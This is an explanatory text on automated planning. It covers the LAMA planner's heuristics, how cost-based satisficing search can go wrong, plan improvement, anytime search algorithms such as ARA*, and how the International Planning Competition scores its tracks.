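LAMA then works backwards from the goal and collects the three actions it needs, which are unload, load and drive. A real plan needs a fourth action, the drive back to R. The relaxed plan omits it because, in the relaxed task, the truck is still at R after it has driven to L. At the earlier action costs, the relaxed plan costs 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, compared with 12 for the real one. LAMA adds the relaxed plan's cost to its number of actions, which gives an estimate of 7 + 3 = 10.

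The other heuristic counts landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. LAMA finds them mainly by reasoning backwards from the goal. The package can only reach R if the truck unloads it there, so it must first be in the truck, which requires the truck to be at L. Deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard in general, so LAMA uses quick tests that miss some landmarks. With two trucks, neither "package in truck 1" nor "package in truck 2" is a landmark, but LAMA can use the weaker condition that one of them must become true.

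In the example with one truck, LAMA starts with three landmarks to achieve: truck at L, package in truck, and package at R. Driving to L achieves one of them, but the count stays at three because the truck now has to get back to R to unload. FF's estimate is also three actions before and after the drive. In a large task, many states can share the same estimate, and the search needs another way to choose between them.

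LAMA marks some actions as preferred, mainly those that could come next in a relaxed plan. For each heuristic, it keeps one queue of all new states and another of only those reached by a preferred action. It normally takes states from each queue in turn, but whenever it finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it takes the next 1,000 states from the preferred queues. It also saves time by filing each new state under its parent's estimate and calculating the state's own estimate only when expanding it.

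Hoffmann's analysis of 30 benchmark domains helps explain why searches like this are fast. In 24 of the domains, any state that has a relaxed plan also has a real one, so the heuristic detects every dead end. In 12 of those, a search guided by h+ can always reach a better state within a fixed number of actions, however large the task. FF's search algorithm would solve every task in these 12 domains in polynomial time, given exact h+ values. Gripper and Logistics are among the easiest domains in his classification. In *Continuing Plan Quality Optimisation*, Siddiqui and Haslum (2015) ran LAMA on large tasks for up to seven hours each. It found a first plan in under ten minutes for 92.3% of the tasks it solved.

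### Why the first plan can cost any amount

Greedy best-first search looks only at the estimated remaining cost, so it can choose a very expensive action that leads close to the goal. This can happen even with a perfect heuristic:

```
start --1--> A --2--> goal    (cost 3)
start --M--> B --1--> goal    (cost M + 1)
```

The exact remaining cost is 2 from A and 1 from B, so the search expands B and returns the plan of cost M + 1. This plan costs ten times as much as the cheapest if M is 29 and a hundred times as much if M is 299, and the ratio has no upper limit. Weighted A* would compare 1 + 2w for A with M + w for B, and would choose A if M is greater than 1 + w.

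LAMA would avoid this mistake. It queues both A and B under their parent's estimate and breaks the tie by choosing the one with the cheaper last action. But it ignores the cost of the whole path, which Richter and Westphal left out to save time and memory, so its first search has no guarantee either.

### How much the first plans cost in practice

Richter and Westphal tested LAMA on nine competition domains with 30 tasks each. They scored each plan by dividing the best known plan's cost by that plan's cost, so a plan that costs twice as much as the best known one scores 0.5. The table gives LAMA's average score for first plans on the tasks it solved, along with results for a version whose heuristics ignored action costs. The averages come from rounded totals, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

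| Domain | LAMA, tasks solved | LAMA, first-plan score | Ignoring costs, tasks solved | Ignoring costs, first-plan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARC Printer | 23 | 0.91 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Cyber Security | 30 | 0.89 | 30 | 0.68 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 0.79 | 23 | 0.78 |
| Transport | 30 | 0.77 | 29 | 0.83 |
| Peg Solitaire | 30 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Scanalyzer | 30 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.73 |
| Woodworking | 30 | 0.67 | 28 | 0.71 |
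| Elevators | 25 | 0.64 | 30 | 0.77 |
| Openstacks | 30 | 0.46 | 30 | 0.43 |
| All domains | 252 | 0.72 | 254 | 0.72 |

A score of 0.72 means that a plan costs about 1.4 times as much as the best known one. The true gap may be larger, since the best known plans are not always optimal. LAMA's later searches raised its average to 0.90 within the 30-minute limit.

The quality of first plans can also vary widely around the average. *An Approach to Temporal Planning and Scheduling* (2011) compared the first plans of another planner, LPG-td, with optimal plans for tasks from the 2004 competition. About 60% of the first plans were optimal or within 1% of optimal, but about 25% were more than 50% worse than optimal. Like the tests of weighted A* on competition tasks, this comparison covers only tasks that optimal planners could solve.

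### Wasted actions and poor routes

A plan can cost too much because it contains unnecessary actions. If a robot picks up a ball, puts it down in the same place and picks it up again, deleting two of those actions shortens the plan. A plan can also cost too much when every action in it is necessary. The one-armed plans for Gripper need every one of their trips, so deleting actions cannot shorten them. A shorter plan needs new actions that use the second arm.

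LAMA's worst domain, Openstacks, has the same problem. A factory makes one product at a time, and every partly complete order takes up a stack of storage space. Opening a stack costs 1, and all other actions cost 0. Any sequence of products gives a valid plan, but a good sequence finishes some orders before starting others. Starting an order is a landmark, so the landmark heuristic favors starting orders early, and LAMA's first plans open many stacks at once. Landmarks only describe what a plan must achieve, so they cannot express that it should avoid opening another stack. Without landmarks, the average first-plan score was 0.66 instead of 0.46.

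However, they do make the search much faster in this domain, which leaves more time to improve the plan. After 30 minutes, the versions with and without landmarks had almost the same score.

### When attention to cost slows the search

Richter and Westphal found that using a heuristic that estimates cost, in order to find cheaper plans, often made it harder to find any plan at all. They switched landmarks off and compared two forms of FF's heuristic, one that counts actions and one that adds up their costs. The planner solved 254 of the 270 tasks with the first and 224 with the second. With landmarks on, the version guided purely by cost solved 249, so landmarks made up for most of the loss.

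The difference was largest in Elevators, where slow and fast elevators carry passengers between floors. The search solved all 30 tasks when it counted actions, but only 15 when it added up their costs. On those 15, the cost-based search also found worse plans, with an average score of 0.58 against 0.67. Its heuristic favoured slow elevators, which are usually cheaper for one passenger considered alone, so the plans had more changes between elevators and missed the savings from several passengers sharing a fast one.

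Cost estimates also made useful moves look bad. Suppose a slow elevator has to visit floors 0, 4 and 8, and moving it n floors costs 6 + n. In the relaxed task, an elevator never leaves the floor where it starts, so the estimate covers only the journeys from there to the other two floors:

| Current floor | Relaxed journeys | Estimated cost | Estimated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | To 0 and to 8 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2 |
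| 0 | To 4 and to 8 | 10 + 14 = 24 | 2 |

Leaving the middle floor raises the cost estimate by 4, even when it is the right action. A search that follows this estimate therefore tries many other actions first, such as letting different groups of passengers board, which has zero cost. The estimated number of actions does not rise, so a search that uses it gets past this point more easily. In the cost-based search, typically more than 35% of states looked worse than the best state found so far, and up to 80% did on large tasks, compared with typically about 10% when the heuristic counted actions.

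The limit on how many passengers fit in an elevator made things worse, because it made the heuristic a poor guide to which passengers should board. When Richter and Westphal removed this limit, the cost-based search solved 29 tasks.

In Cyber Security, by contrast, taking action costs into account clearly helped. The tasks involve stealing information from a computer network, and an action's cost represents the risk of exposure. A search that ignored costs often produced plans that involved entering other people's offices or emailing viruses, while the cost-based search found longer but less risky ways to use software. Relaxed plans are very accurate in this domain, so the extra length did little harm.

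LAMA adds the two estimates as a compromise, but the results depend on the scale of the costs. In PARC Printer, where actions cost from 2,000 to more than 200,000, the number of actions has almost no influence on the sum. Richter and Westphal concluded that LAMA would have scored slightly higher in the competition if its heuristics had ignored costs.

### A counter that traps cost-based search

In 2011, Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati argued in *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* that these difficulties have a general cause. When some actions cost far less than others, a search ordered by cost will try enormous numbers of low-cost actions before it tries one high-cost action, even if that action would almost solve the task.

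Their simplest example is a counter with k bits, which starts at 0 and must reach 2^k − 2. The only actions are adding 1 and subtracting 1, and the counter wraps around, so subtracting 1 from 0 gives 2^k − 1. Every action costs 1 except the step between 0 and 2^k − 1, which costs 2^(k−1) in either direction. With 10 bits, the two direct plans are:

| Plan | Actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep adding 1 | 1,022 | 1,022 |
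| Subtract 1 twice | 2 | 512 + 1 = 513 |

Subtracting twice is both the shortest plan and the cheapest. A search that considers the shortest paths first finds it almost immediately, but one that considers the cheapest paths first has to count up past 500 before it tries the step that costs 512, and with 30 bits it would have to count past 500 million.

The example has no heuristic, but Cushing and colleagues intend it to represent the search that remains after a heuristic has helped as much as it can. They also point out that if the goal is less than halfway up, the cost-based search finds it in half the time. But they argue that with a very large counter, either search can reach only goals within a modest number of steps from 0, and the cost-based search cannot reach those on the expensive side.

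The trap is worse in a typical planning task, because the search can choose among several low-cost actions at each step. If it has two such choices per step, and a high-cost action costs as much as ten low-cost ones, it may try 2^10 = 1,024 sequences of low-cost actions before the high-cost one.

Cushing and colleagues tested LAMA on a travel domain in which a flight costs 7,000 or 10,000, while boarding or leaving a plane costs 1. With five cities, four planes and eight passengers, each arrangement of the planes allows 9^8, or about 43 million, arrangements of the passengers. Because moving passengers on and off planes costs so little, a cost-based search may go through nearly all of these before it tries another flight.

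They compared LAMA with a modified version, LAMA-size, which orders its search by the number of actions on what appears to be the cheapest path. It uses actual costs only to discard paths that cannot improve on the best plan so far. The scores combine the number of tasks solved with the cost of the best plans found:

| Domain | LAMA | LAMA-size |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Elevators | 79.2% | 93.6% |
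| Woodworking | 76.6% | 64.1% |

Cushing and colleagues had chosen Woodworking as a likely counterexample because its costs vary by a factor of less than 100, compared with about 10,000 in the travel domain. They suggest that a planner could check this ratio and choose its search accordingly.

The trap did not worsen LAMA's first plan. On the larger travel tasks, LAMA and LAMA-size found the same first plan, but LAMA then failed to complete any of its later searches, while LAMA-size found cheaper plans. Cushing and colleagues think LAMA's first search succeeded because the planner queues states by their parent's estimate. This makes it follow a promising series of cheap actions to the end, for example by boarding all the passengers at once, before going back to alternatives. SapaReplan, a simpler planner, found no plans with a cost-based search unless it gave the heuristic a large weight.

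### Removing actions that the plan does not need

A planner can try to improve a finished plan instead of continuing the search. *A Survey on Plan Optimization* (Bercher, Haslum and Muise, 2024) reviews methods for doing this. The simplest method deletes unnecessary actions. It tries removing an action and every later action that depends on it, and leaves them out if the rest of the plan still reaches the goal.

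This takes polynomial time but can miss some savings. Finding the cheapest valid plan that deletion can produce is NP-hard, because it may require considering every combination of actions. The difference is usually small. In a 2014 experiment by Balyo, Chrpa and Kilani, a greedy method that started by removing the most expensive unnecessary actions achieved over 80% of the best possible saving for all but one combination of planner and domain. However, that percentage is relative to what deletion alone can save, which is nothing in a one-armed Gripper plan.

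The order of the actions can also hide waste. Bercher and colleagues give an example in which block A is on block C, while B and D are on the table. A robot with one gripper has to put A on B and D on C.

| Step | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take A off C | Take A off C |
| 2 | Put A on the table | Put A on the table |
| 3 | Pick up D | Pick up A |
| 4 | Put D on C | Put A on B |
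| 5 | Pick up A | Pick up D |
| 6 | Put A on B | Put D on C |

In the original order, every action is necessary because the robot must free its gripper before it can pick up D. In the new order, the robot puts A down and immediately picks it up again, so steps 2 and 3 can be removed, leaving four actions.

### Replanning parts of a plan

Siddiqui and Haslum use block deordering to find such rearrangements. Ordinary deordering lets two groups of actions swap places only if the robot could also mix their actions in any way, which is impossible here because it cannot pick up A while holding D. Block deordering treats "pick up D, put D on C" as one block and "pick up A, put A on B" as another. Each block starts and ends with an empty gripper, so the robot can carry them out in either order as long as it finishes one before starting the other.

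Their system, BDPO2, uses this freedom to choose a section of the plan and runs another planner to find a lower-cost replacement. The planner does a bounded-cost search on this small task, with the limit set below the section's current cost. BDPO2 accepts only replacements that lower the cost of the whole plan, and repeats the process with other sections.

Replacing a section of a plan can correct a poor route as well as remove waste. In the one-armed Gripper plan with 4 balls, the robot takes 7 actions to move two balls: pick up, move, put down, return, pick up, move, put down. A planner given only this section could find a two-armed version with 5 actions. Replacing the section for the other two balls in the same way, with one return trip in between, gives an optimal plan of 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 actions. In Openstacks, replacing a small section may not be enough, because the number of open stacks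 depends on the order of products across the whole plan.

Siddiqui and Haslum tested BDPO2 on 182 large tasks, starting from the best plans LAMA found in an hour or from those of another planner, IBaCoP2. LAMA's average quality score rose by only 2.7% between the first hour and the seventh, although the best plans found by any method showed that a rise of at least 14.6% was possible. BDPO2 kept finding improvements during this time.

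The best results came from first using a method by Nakhost and Müller, which searches the states close to the current plan for shortcuts. It made 94.8% of its improvements within ten minutes but then ran out of memory, and BDPO2 improved its plans further. In a separate test on plans that were already good, BDPO2 achieved about 40% more improvement with block deordering than without it.

More recent work has also used block deordering for purposes other than lowering cost. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) describes methods that replace blocks to give an agent more freedom in the order in which it carries out a plan.

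These methods improve a plan without showing how far it is from optimal. To show that, a planner needs a lower bound on C*. Bercher and colleagues suggest raising such a bound step by step while another method lowers the plan's cost. They also leave open whether some plans are both far from optimal and hard to improve, and whether current planners produce such plans.

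## Anytime search that improves a plan until time runs out

After finding its first plan, LAMA keeps looking for lower-cost ones until its time limit. Algorithms that work this way are called anytime algorithms, a term that comes from *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988). The paper gives the example of a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. A longer analysis makes a correct answer more likely, but the time available varies. A method that always takes ten seconds won't finish when the robot has eight, and can't use the extra time when it has thirty.

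Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a robot can suspend and resume with little overhead, that can return an answer at any moment, and whose answers improve predictably with more time.

### Performance profiles and deadlines

A performance profile is a curve of expected answer quality against computing time. Researchers often measure a plan's quality as C*/C, the optimal cost divided by the plan's cost, and substitute the best known cost when they do not know C*. In the delivery robot example, a search reached plan C after one second, plan B after five and plan A after sixty. Quality is therefore 0 during the first second, then 0.71, then 0.91, and 1 from the sixtieth second on. A single run gives a stepped curve like this one, and an average over many tasks gives a smoother curve.

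A robot with several decisions to make can use the profiles to divide its time among them. When every profile shows diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy's scheduler gives each slice of time to the decision that will gain most from it.

Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein later distinguished interruptible algorithms, which a user can stop at any moment, from contract algorithms, which must be given the deadline at the start. A contract algorithm may have no answer before its deadline. A user can make it interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling the deadline each time from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the latest answer. If the user interrupts just before 15 seconds, the 8-second run is unfinished, so the user gets the answer from the 4-second run. Once the first run is complete, not knowing the deadline increases the time needed for the same answer by at most a factor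 of four.

### Lowering the weight in rounds

In 2003, Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun turned weighted A* into an anytime algorithm called Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*). It starts with a large weight w to find a plan quickly, then repeatedly lowers w and searches again until w is 1. Each new round keeps the cost of the best path found to every state, re-sorts the open nodes under the new weight, and continues from there rather than restarting from the initial state. A round ends when no open node has a g + w·h below the cost of the current plan.

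After each round, ARA* reports the plan with a bound on its suboptimality. The bound is the smaller of w, the factor that weighted A* already guarantees, and the plan's cost divided by the lowest unweighted f among the nodes ARA* still has to expand.

The search runs three rounds on the delivery robot's task, with weights of 16, 3 and 1. As before, plan A goes through the corridor (g = 2, h = 6), plan C through the courtyard (g = 5, h = 4), and plan E straight to the office at a cost of 40.

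| w | State expanded | Plan | Cost | Lowest f remaining | Bound reported | True C/C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Depot | E | 40 | 8 | 40/8 = 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Courtyard | C | 14 | 8 | 14/8 = 1.75 | 1.4 |
| 1 | Corridor | A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The first round is an ordinary weighted A* search, which returns plan E at this weight. With w = 3, the courtyard has a value of 17 and the corridor 20, so ARA* expands the courtyard and finds plan C, whose cost of 14 is below 20. With w = 1, the corridor's value is 8, and expanding it gives plan A. Three separate weighted A* searches would have needed 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 expansions instead of 3.

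In a larger graph, the search may find a lower-cost path to a state it has already expanded in the same round. ARA* sets the state aside until the next round, which does not affect the guarantee if the heuristic is consistent.

Likhachev and colleagues tested ARA* on a simulated robot arm with six joints, where moving the joints near the base cost more. They started with w = 10 and measured how long each method took to guarantee a plan within 4.5 times the optimal cost:

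| Method | Expansions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ARA* | 59,000 | 11.7 seconds |
| One continued search with a fixed w | Over 4 million | 8.8 minutes |
| A new weighted A* search for each w | 12.5 million | 27.4 minutes |

The last method was at a disadvantage because w fell in steps of only 0.02, and each step required a complete new search. In an easier setting, where A* could find an optimal plan in 5.3 minutes, ARA* took 5.5 minutes to reach and prove the same result, about 4% longer in exchange for having a plan ready throughout the search.

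Newer algorithms apply the anytime approach to other searches. *A-MHA* (2025) applies it to a search that combines several inadmissible heuristics with an admissible one, and for which the user previously had to set a fixed bound. *Probabilistic Focal Search* includes an anytime version of the random method for raising f_min. On GCTSP, a type of travelling salesman problem, this version outperformed every other anytime algorithm tested.

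### Continuing the same search

*Anytime Heuristic Search*, by Hansen and Zhou, proposed a simpler method. The planner runs weighted A* with a fixed w and keeps searching after it finds the first plan. From then on, it discards every node whose f is at least the cost of the best plan so far, since no such node can lead to a cheaper one. When no open nodes remain, the best plan is optimal. Until then, the lowest f on the open list gives a bound, as in ARA*, and the bound improves even though w stays the same. *AOC-CBS* (2026), on multi-agent path planning, describes an anytime focal search that reports the same ratio with its plans.

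Hansen and Zhou ran their algorithm with w = 2 on competition tasks that A* could also solve. The last column gives the share of its total expansions that the search had made by the time it found the optimal plan. It used the rest to prove the plan optimal.

| Task | A*, seconds | Continued search, seconds | Expansions before the optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-8 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| Depots-7 | 367.8 | 249.1 | 0.5% |
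| Freecell-3 | 170.0 | 146.2 | 1.7% |
| Satellite-6 | 151.5 | 138.8 | 14.3% |
| Psr-46 | 343.2 | 348.0 | 69.0% |
| Elevator-12 | 560.6 | 569.7 | 98.6% |

On most of these tasks, a user who stopped the search early would have had an optimal plan without knowing it. The continued search was often faster than A* even though it expanded slightly more nodes, because an early plan lets it discard many nodes without storing them. In the last two tasks, it found no plan until late. With a weight of 10, it found the optimal plan earlier, after 4.8% of the expansions in Psr-46 and 21.4% in Elevator-12. But with a weight of 5, it ran out of memory in Freecell-3 before finding any plan.

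Hansen and Zhou also criticized ARA* for setting states aside, because this delays the improvement of every path through them. When both algorithms lowered w from 2 in steps of 0.1, ARA* needed 5.9 million expansions in Freecell-3, while the continued search needed 2.7 million. Hansen and Zhou suggested that the delay does less harm in problems like the robot arm, which have a huge number of plans with nearly the same cost.

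### Throwing away the open list

In *The Joy of Forgetting*, Richter, Thayer and Ruml (2010) found that a planner can do better by discarding some of its work. They noticed this while building a planner for the 2008 competition, which allowed 30 minutes per task. According to their 2009 talk on the same research, a series of independent weighted A* searches seemed to beat one continued search. LAMA runs such a series after its greedy first search, lowering the weight each time and using the cost of its best plan to discard paths that already cost as much. Its heuristics can overestimate, so the weights control how greedy the search is but guarantee nothing about the plan's quality.

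Restarts help because a greedy search leaves its open list full of nodes near the goal it has just found. These nodes have low h values, so even after the weight drops, the search tends to expand them before it returns to decisions near the start. If the plan is bad because of an early decision, the planner spends its time making small changes to the end of it.

The largest standard Gripper task, with 42 balls, shows this clearly. All the methods began with a plan that moved almost every ball separately:

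| Method | First plan | Second plan | Third plan | First action changed in third plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting | 165 actions | 163 | 125 | 1 |
| ARA* | 165 actions | 163 | 161 | 145 |
| Continuing | 165 actions | 163 | 161 | 145 |

The robot saves two actions on each trip when it carries two balls instead of one. The searches that kept their open lists made only a few such changes, all near the end of the plan, and found nothing better in the remaining 29 minutes. The restarted search went back to the first action and had an optimal plan after 0.84 seconds.

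When it restarts, Richter and colleagues' algorithm empties the open list but keeps each state's heuristic value and the best path found to it. Calculating heuristics took about 80% of the time in their planning experiments, so expanding the same states again added little time. They compared the methods on 1,096 competition tasks, with weights of 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. Restarting produced the best plan found by any method on 65% of the tasks, and no other method did so on more than 51%. It beat the other methods based on weighted A* in 40% of the domains and roughly matched them in the rest.

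An experiment on artificial search trees supports their explanation. Restarting had a clear advantage when a state's heuristic error resembled its parent's, which made whole regions look better than they were. When the errors were independent, the advantage mostly disappeared.

The ranking can differ outside planning. Thayer and Ruml's 2010 study, also called *Anytime Heuristic Search*, compared the three approaches on eight benchmarks, including grid maps and puzzles, and ARA*'s approach did best overall. On one set of grid maps, Thayer and Ruml scored each method by the area under its performance profile over 300 seconds, so a perfect score was 300. With weighted A* as the underlying search, ARA*'s approach scored 299, restarting scored 288 and continuing scored 263. Postponing repeated expansions helps on grids because many routes lead to the same cell. They found the bias towards nodes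 near the goal in only one benchmark, a robot vacuum-cleaning task.

### A robot that starts driving before the plan is finished

Likhachev and colleagues developed ARA* for an outdoor robot that had to drive fast among obstacles. They tested it on a site of about 91 by 94 metres. A route planned only from map positions included sharp turns where the robot would have had to stop, so they added the robot's orientation and speed to each state, which gave more than 20 million states.

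Finding an optimal plan took 11.2 seconds. ARA*, starting with w = 2.5, found a plan in 0.56 seconds, and the robot set off at once. The planner kept improving the route ahead while the robot drove, rather than stopping at a deadline. After 25 seconds, the robot was well on its way with an optimal plan for the rest of the journey, whereas with the optimal planner it would still have been near the start.

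The planner made this possible by searching backwards from the destination. The start of the search then stayed fixed as the robot moved, so earlier work remained valid. However, later improvements could only affect the road ahead, so they could not undo a detour the robot had already driven. The robot could also discover new obstacles, which ARA\* was not designed to handle. *Anytime Dynamic A\** (Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues, 2005) extended the algorithm to repair its plan when the map changes, and described two applications on outdoor robots.

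### Deciding when to stop

An anytime planner stops by itself only when it has proved its plan optimal. Otherwise a user, a competition's time limit or another program has to stop it. A reported bound on how far the plan is from optimal helps in deciding when to stop, because a plan known to be within 2% of optimal can improve only slightly.

The general rule is to continue as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the time it takes. Suppose that each second of waiting has a price in the same units as plan cost. The delivery robot's total cost is then:

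| Price of a second | Stop at 1 s with plan C | Stop at 5 s with plan B | Stop at 60 s with plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.01 | 11.05 | **10.60** |
| 0.1 | 14.10 | **11.50** | 16.00 |
| 1 | **15.00** | 16.00 | 70.00 |

Dean and Boddy considered the case in which only the total time spent planning and carrying out the plan matters. A robot should then stop planning when another second of planning would shorten execution by less than a second.

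Eric Horvitz presented a related analysis in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). His example is a computer that monitors a patient in intensive care and estimates the probability of a disease. The estimate becomes more precise with time, but a late answer is worth less, so he multiplies its value by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0. The product rises and then declines, and the computer should act when it peaks. If the patient suddenly runs short of oxygen, the factor falls faster and the peak comes sooner. A cruder method that makes quick early progress may then be better. Horvitz used schematic curves for this argument, not measurements.

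In practice, the improvement is hard to predict. Simon had objected that nobody can make such estimates in a complicated situation. Performance profiles from earlier tasks make some estimates possible, but an individual run can differ greatly from the average. In the Gripper task, the second plan saved 2 actions and the third saved 38, so a user who expected diminishing returns would have stopped too soon. When plans stop improving, that is also weak evidence that they are nearly optimal. In Siddiqui and Haslum's seven-hour runs, LAMA's plans hardly improved after the first hour, although other methods found better ones.

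Hansson and Mayer's *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, from the late 1980s, argues that computing time should count as part of a solution's quality. It compares a planner's user to a general choosing between two colonels. One would produce a brilliant, safe battle plan in three days, and the other a somewhat risky one in three hours. If both plans were already finished, the general would take the first. But he has to choose a colonel before either plan exists, so if time is short he should choose the second.

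They then argue that no algorithm can guarantee the best solution in this broader sense. To return a path, an algorithm must generate at least the nodes on it. If it generates any others, its solution is not the best, because a search that went straight along the path would have found the same plan with less work. But an algorithm that generates no other nodes cannot know that its path is the best, because it has looked at no alternatives.

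This argument sets a very high standard, since it compares a real search with one that happened to guess every step correctly. A planner can still choose the method with the best expected result given what it knows, which is the standard Horvitz proposed. Hansson and Mayer similarly conclude that the planner should search until acting has a higher expected utility than searching further.

They also describe a test on the eight-tile sliding puzzle, in which a program chose how many moves ahead a simple search should look. The user valued a 20-move solution after 8 minutes about as much as a 93-move solution after 4 minutes. The program's choice was the best available 88.3% of the time, and its worst choices lost less than 0.1% in utility. However, the program could model the behaviour of this small puzzle in advance, which is much harder to do for a new planning task.

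### What the planner does with unlimited time

Hansen and Zhou proved that their algorithm always ends with an optimal plan, given an admissible heuristic and enough memory. Suppose it stopped with a plan whose cost C was greater than the optimal cost C*. Then it must have discarded some node n on an optimal path without expanding it. But the algorithm discards n only if f(n) ≥ C, and f(n) ≤ C* < C, so it cannot have discarded n. It also cannot run forever, because only a finite number of paths have a low enough cost to consider.

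ARA* reaches the same point when w falls to 1. A restarting planner with LAMA's heuristics would also reach it, but far more slowly. Since h may overestimate, the planner cannot use f to rule out a node and has to expand every state it can reach for less than C*. On large tasks it will run out of time or memory long before it finishes.

Only the time limit, therefore, keeps an anytime planner from optimizing fully. Under Simon's rule with a threshold of 12, the delivery robot accepts plan B and stops, even if it has an hour left. An anytime planner with the same hour continues searching and finds plan A. On a computer twelve times as fast, it would find plan A in the five seconds it previously needed to find plan B, with the same objective and time limit. A stopping rule that penalizes search time has the same property, because further search takes less time on a faster computer and so incurs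 a smaller penalty.

If ARA* has to stop after its first round, the robot carries out plan E, which has the highest cost of the five. A short time limit therefore does not lead to low-cost plans either.

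## The International Planning Competition and its separate tracks

Many of the tasks and time limits in the experiments described so far come from the International Planning Competition. Drew McDermott and a committee set it up in 1998, when five planners took part, and researchers have repeated it every two to five years since. It gave the field shared benchmarks and a common language for describing tasks, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The organizers' scoring rules also affect what kind of planner researchers build.

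The first three competitions judged planners that prove their plans optimal together with planners that do not. Hoffmann and Edelkamp, who organized the 2004 competition, gave optimal planners a separate track, which seven systems entered. In *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* (2011), they argue that the old practice was unfair because optimal planners are "essentially solving a different problem", one that is much harder in most benchmark domains.

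The competition's organizers defined an optimal planner as one that proves a guarantee on the quality of its plan, and a satisficing planner as one that proves only that its plan is correct. They had called the second kind "sub-optimal" during the competition, but later changed the term to "satisficing" because such a planner may well find an optimal plan without proving that it is optimal.

The definition of an optimal planner, read literally, would also cover weighted A*, which guarantees a plan whose cost is at most w times the minimum. But no classical track since then has required such a guarantee.

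### From counting wins to scoring plans

According to *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026), the 2004 and 2006 competitions scored each planner by the number of domains in which it outperformed all its rivals. In 2008, the satisficing track for sequential planning, where actions have costs but no durations, introduced a score based on the cost of each plan.

This score did not depend on speed. Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey explain in *What you always wanted to know about the deterministic part* that they added an agile track in 2014 to encourage planners for applications that need a plan as soon as possible. The 2018 competition also had a cost-bounded track, which set a maximum plan cost for each task.

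| Track | Years | Score for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Since 2004 | 1 for an optimal plan, otherwise 0 |
| Satisficing | Since 2004, with a cost score since 2008 | C*/C, or 0 without a plan |
| Agile | Since 2014 | 1 − log(T)/log(300) for a plan found after T seconds, or 0 without a plan |
| Cost-bounded | 2018 | 1 for a plan within the budget, otherwise 0 |

The agile formula, in use since 2018, gives a full point for any plan found within a second. In 2023, planners had 5 minutes per task in the agile track and 30 minutes in the other two. A planner's total is the sum of its scores on all tasks.

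Suppose three planners attempt the delivery robot's task. One returns plan C after a second, another returns plan B after five seconds, and another returns plan A after a minute:

| Plan returned | Cost | Time | Optimal track | Satisficing track | Agile track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 14 | 1 s | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| B | 11 | 5 s | 0 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| A | 10 | 60 s | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |

The satisficing and agile tracks rank the three planners in opposite orders. In the optimal track, a planner takes a risk if it returns a plan without proving it optimal. Under the 2014 rules, a planner that returned a suboptimal plan lost all its points for that domain, and the organizers would disqualify it for doing so in more than one domain. No planner incurred either penalty.

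The agile score is logarithmic in time, so halving the time always adds about 0.12, whether from 200 seconds to 100 or from 4 to 2. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) explains that this formula was chosen because tasks become exponentially harder as they grow. A plan found after 17 seconds earns about half a point, and one found after 200 seconds earns 0.07.

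### No plan is good enough

The satisficing track sets no cost threshold for a good enough plan. The next table compares its score with a rule that accepts any plan with a cost of 12 or less. The last column divides each increase in the satisficing score by the decrease in plan cost from the row above.

| Plan | Cost | Score with a budget of 12 | C*/C | Gain in C*/C per unit of cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
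| E | 40 | 0 | 0.25 | |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.013 |
| C | 14 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.036 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.065 |
| A | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.091 |

With a budget, a planner gains nothing by improving on plan B. In the satisficing track, the score keeps rising until the plan is optimal, and each unit of cost saved adds more to the score as the plan gets closer to the lowest cost. A planner that followed Simon's rule with a threshold of 12 would stop at plan B and lose 0.09 points.

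Stopping early has no advantage either. Vallati and colleagues note that planners with equally good plans got the same score regardless of how long they took. An entrant should therefore keep searching for lower-cost plans until the 30 minutes end or it proves its plan optimal. In Ruml's terms, the track is a contract setting, in which the planner minimizes plan cost before a known deadline.

Any plan still scores much more than none, and even plan E gets 0.25. A planner that finds plans at twice the optimal cost for 100 tasks scores the same as one that finds optimal plans for 50 and fails on the rest. This scoring suits LAMA, which first finds any plan and then improves it.

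The cost-bounded track came closest to Simon's satisficing. Coles and colleagues saw great room for improvement in algorithms designed for cost bounds, but the 2023 organizers offered only the optimal, satisficing and agile tracks.

### Choosing a reference plan

To calculate C*/C, the organizers need the optimal cost C*, which they may not know for a large task. In 2014 they replaced C* with the lowest plan cost that any entrant had found. A planner's score on a task, and possibly its rank, then depended on which other planners took part.

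Suppose planner X solves the robot's task with plan D and planner Y solves it with plan E. On another task, X finds a plan of cost 20 and Y finds one of cost 11.

| Best plan for the robot's task | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D, from X | 20/20 + 11/20 = 1.55 | 20/40 + 11/11 = 1.50 |
| Plan A, from another entrant | 10/20 + 11/20 = 1.05 | 10/40 + 11/11 = 1.25 |

X is ahead of Y until another planner finds plan A. Y is then ahead, even though the plans from X and Y have not changed.

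Taitler and colleagues stress that the reference plan should be independent of the participants. They had optimal reference plans for most of the 2023 tasks, and plans at least as good as any participant's for most of the others. In very few cases they had to use a participant's plan.

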